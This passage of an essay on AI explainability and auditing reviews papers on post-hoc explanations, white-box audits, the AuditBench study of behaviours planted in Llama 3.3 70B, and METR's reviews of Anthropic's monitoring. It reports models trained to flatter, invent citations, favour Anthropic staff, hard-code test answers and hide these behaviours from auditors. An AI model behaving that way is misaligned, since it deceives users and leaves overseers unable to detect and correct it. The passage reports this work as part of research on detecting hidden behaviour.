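An examiner has to query the system to find out whether an explanation has anything to do with it. Bordt and colleagues argue that this makes the owner's explanation redundant, because the examiner can test directly for whatever worries them. A supervisor who resubmitted this applicant's details with a different address would see the 30 points at once, and could then compare approval rates for different groups on data they chose themselves.

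This argument is against explanations that the owner supplies, not against the methods themselves. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may look much like an explanation algorithm, but hold that the important difference is who designs and runs them. An examiner still has to choose among methods that disagree. A newspaper looking for a story has its own reasons to prefer one result, and a company can respond with another, as the disagreeing mimics of Amazon's rankings showed. Investigators can limit this problem by choosing and publishing their method and settings before they see any results.

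The argument is also less useful to applicants, who usually can't make queries. Refused applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they receive, which Bordt and colleagues mention as a limited form of query access. Otherwise, each applicant has only what the lender tells them.

Bordt and colleagues go further and deny that a complicated model has a "true internal reason" for a decision at all. Even an examiner with the source code and the training data could check only that the owner had run a method properly, since there would be no correct explanation to compare the result with. This is convincing for any method that divides credit among features. The lender's formula, for example, doesn't determine how to split the 20-point bonus for having both a stable income and an account. But the argument doesn't apply to claims about what the output would have been. A single query can show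 whether "You would have been approved at an address outside the high-risk areas" is true.

A regulator could therefore ask owners for statements of that kind. The 100 counterfactuals in the German credit data may all be true, but the owner can still choose which of them to tell the applicant. A rule could limit that choice, for example by requiring the owner to report every change that would have reversed the decision by itself. For some models and some people, no change would be enough by itself, and the owner would then have to report combinations of changes.

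### Where an imperfect explanation is still useful

Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations can help people who share a goal, such as developers debugging their own model. Two later papers defend such explanations in science and medicine, where the people giving and receiving them often share a goal.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) separates understanding a model from understanding what it predicts. Suppose a model predicts from blood tests who will develop a disease, and SHAP attributes most of the prediction to one protein. A biologist can change that protein's level in cells or animals and see what happens. If the experiment shows that the protein matters, that finding holds whether or not SHAP described the model correctly. Scientists often learn from simplifications they know to be false, and Oh argues that an approximate explanation can likewise lead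 to knowledge if it produces hypotheses that people then test.

Experiments are expensive, so this works only if the explanations are better than chance at picking what to test. Oh cites a proof by Bilodeau and others that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. Bilodeau and others also found that methods built for a specific question can be much more reliable, so the defence is stronger for carefully chosen and validated methods than for a popular method on its default settings.

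An explanation is also limited by the data the model receives. Bordt and colleagues describe a diagnostic model that receives a patient's age and blood pressure but not whether the patient smokes. An explanation of its output could name age when the real cause was smoking. A good experiment might expose the mistake, but the explanation could not have suggested smoking.

Oh assumes that the model is open and accessible, predicts the phenomenon well, and is not a generative model. These assumptions exclude COMPAS, Amazon's rankings and commercial chatbots. The defence also doesn't apply to a refused loan, even if the lender's model is open. The applicant wants to know what the model did, and a study of whether people in certain areas really default more often can't show that.

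Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can help a doctor without reproducing the model's reasoning. They cite a study by Senoner and others in which radiologists using an AI system to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also highlighted the areas behind its prediction. With the highlights, the radiologists were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

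Hatherley and colleagues also report less encouraging studies. In some, explanations increased automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it. In one, people and the AI system together did worse with explanations than without them. In another, people reported about as much trust after explanations that gave no information as after real ones. Hatherley and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks, for instance by making doctors record their own judgment before they see the system's.

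Part of the difference is probably whether the user can check the explanation against something else. A radiologist can look at the highlighted patch and see whether it shows a lesion or a harmless shadow. Drawing an expert's attention to the patch would help even if the network had relied on a mark at the edge of the film, so the gain in accuracy isn't evidence that the explanation is faithful. A study by Wang and Yin, which Hatherley and colleagues also cite, comes closer to testing faithfulness. Its explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when the input changed, and those predictions can be checked against the model itself.

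Radiologists also use the same tool on thousands of scans, so they can learn when its highlights are misleading. Bordt and colleagues argue that a single explanation can be trusted only if its recipient can test it and its provider expects to deal with that person again. A lender may not meet the second condition, because it may never hear from a refused applicant again.

Hatherley and colleagues ask why critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. Human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgment, and we rely on them anyway. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject all imperfect explanations, but an example in their own paper shows its limits. A manager rejects a proposed upgrade and cites the budget, but is really worried that the upgrade would change the manager's role. The budget may be a good justification, but Hatherley and colleagues concede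 that such a justification is not a reliable guide to action, because finding the money wouldn't change the manager's mind.

An applicant is in the same position if a lender says it refused them because of their income when the actual reason was their address. They could find a better-paid job, apply again and still be refused. A doctor deciding on a treatment can use reasons that are sound in themselves, but anyone who wants to reverse or contest a decision needs the reasons that produced it. If a patient sues over a missed lesion, the hospital and the patient no longer share a goal, and the hospital's explanation deserves the same suspicion as the lender's.

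### Whether deeper access finds more

An obvious remedy for the limits of querying is to give investigators access to the model's internals. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Auditors who can only query a system have to guess which inputs will reveal a problem, so their results depend on what they think to try. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

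An auditor with access to gradients can calculate which changes to an input would push the model toward a failure. Casper and colleagues report that people developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's internals, then tried them on the closed model. Auditors can also alter a model's activations directly. This makes some failures easier to find because a single alteration can represent a general idea that might take many different wordings to express in the input.

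Casper and colleagues concede that gradient methods are harder to use on text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, and that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. No one can yet analyse a whole large model thoroughly, either. They argue mainly from what inside access makes possible, so it is still unclear how much an actual auditor would gain from it.

#### A test with planted behaviours

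Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured this by hiding behaviours in language models and sending an AI agent to find them.

1. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy.
2. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in two ways. Some versions learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it.
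3. They trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method gave them only examples of good concealment, while the stricter one also penalised confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.
4. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of a run it made ten guesses, and succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. It made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

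The best tools relied on running the model in unusual ways. One gave it raw text to continue, outside the normal chat format. Another had it write the user's next message instead of a reply, and a third supplied the first words of the model's reply. In the most successful versions, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the tool.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
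| Chat and raw text, with a helper writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and supplying the opening words, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three, without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

No white-box tool matched the three best black-box ones. The steering tool in the last row did harm because the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

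One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered it, and no white-box tool helped. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, some of the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with the milder training against confession.

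#### How far the result generalises

Success depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stricter training. On the latter models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Raw text worked best on the models trained on documents, with success rates of 86.6% and 82.6%, probably because it resembles their training data. The overall figure of 58.0% therefore depends on the mixture of models in the test. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which of their training methods best represents the problems of future frontier models.

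The effect of the white-box tools varied in the same way. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stricter training against confession, the investigator did 3 or 4 points worse with them than with chat alone.

These results don't refute Casper and colleagues, because white-box access includes everything a black-box investigator can do. An auditor with white-box access could also use the best black-box tools, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues tested the tools separately. They also found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence. On a model that cheated at programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code, one tool pointed clearly to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's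 smaller models, might get more out of the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Many public interfaces don't let users have the model continue raw text or write the user's turn, or write the start of the model's reply themselves. An outsider limited to ordinary chat should therefore expect a success rate closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%, and lower if the model hides its behaviour well. At that rate, a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour. If there is an even chance that the model has one, and the investigator never raises a false alarm, one unsuccessful search with ordinary chat lowers the probability from 50% to 0.645 / (0.645 + 1), or about 39%. With the best tool it falls to about 30%. Repeating the search would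 help less than these figures suggest, because an investigator that misses a behaviour once is likely to miss it again for the same reason.

AuditBench also measures only whether an investigator can say what a model does. An investigator can find that a model flatters people without learning what in its training or parameters causes the flattery. A model's written reasoning does not establish the cause either, since the reasons it gives may have played no part in the behaviour.

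### Evidence that only the auditor has seen

Some of the most useful evidence about a model is in its developer's files. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company hadn't intended. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

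Because of those examples, they came to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

Someone with only the public version could see, at most, that Anthropic had removed something, but not that the missing examples counted against the monitoring.

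The review was modest, and Anthropic could veto it or redact any part. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company redacted nothing, and its feedback changed none of their conclusions. Readers still have to rely on their account of what the examples contained.

METR had much more access for a second assessment, published in November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the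 work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster too.

Giving the auditor more access therefore didn't give the public more evidence to examine. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. An agreement about redactions can at least show readers where they are relying on such judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing.
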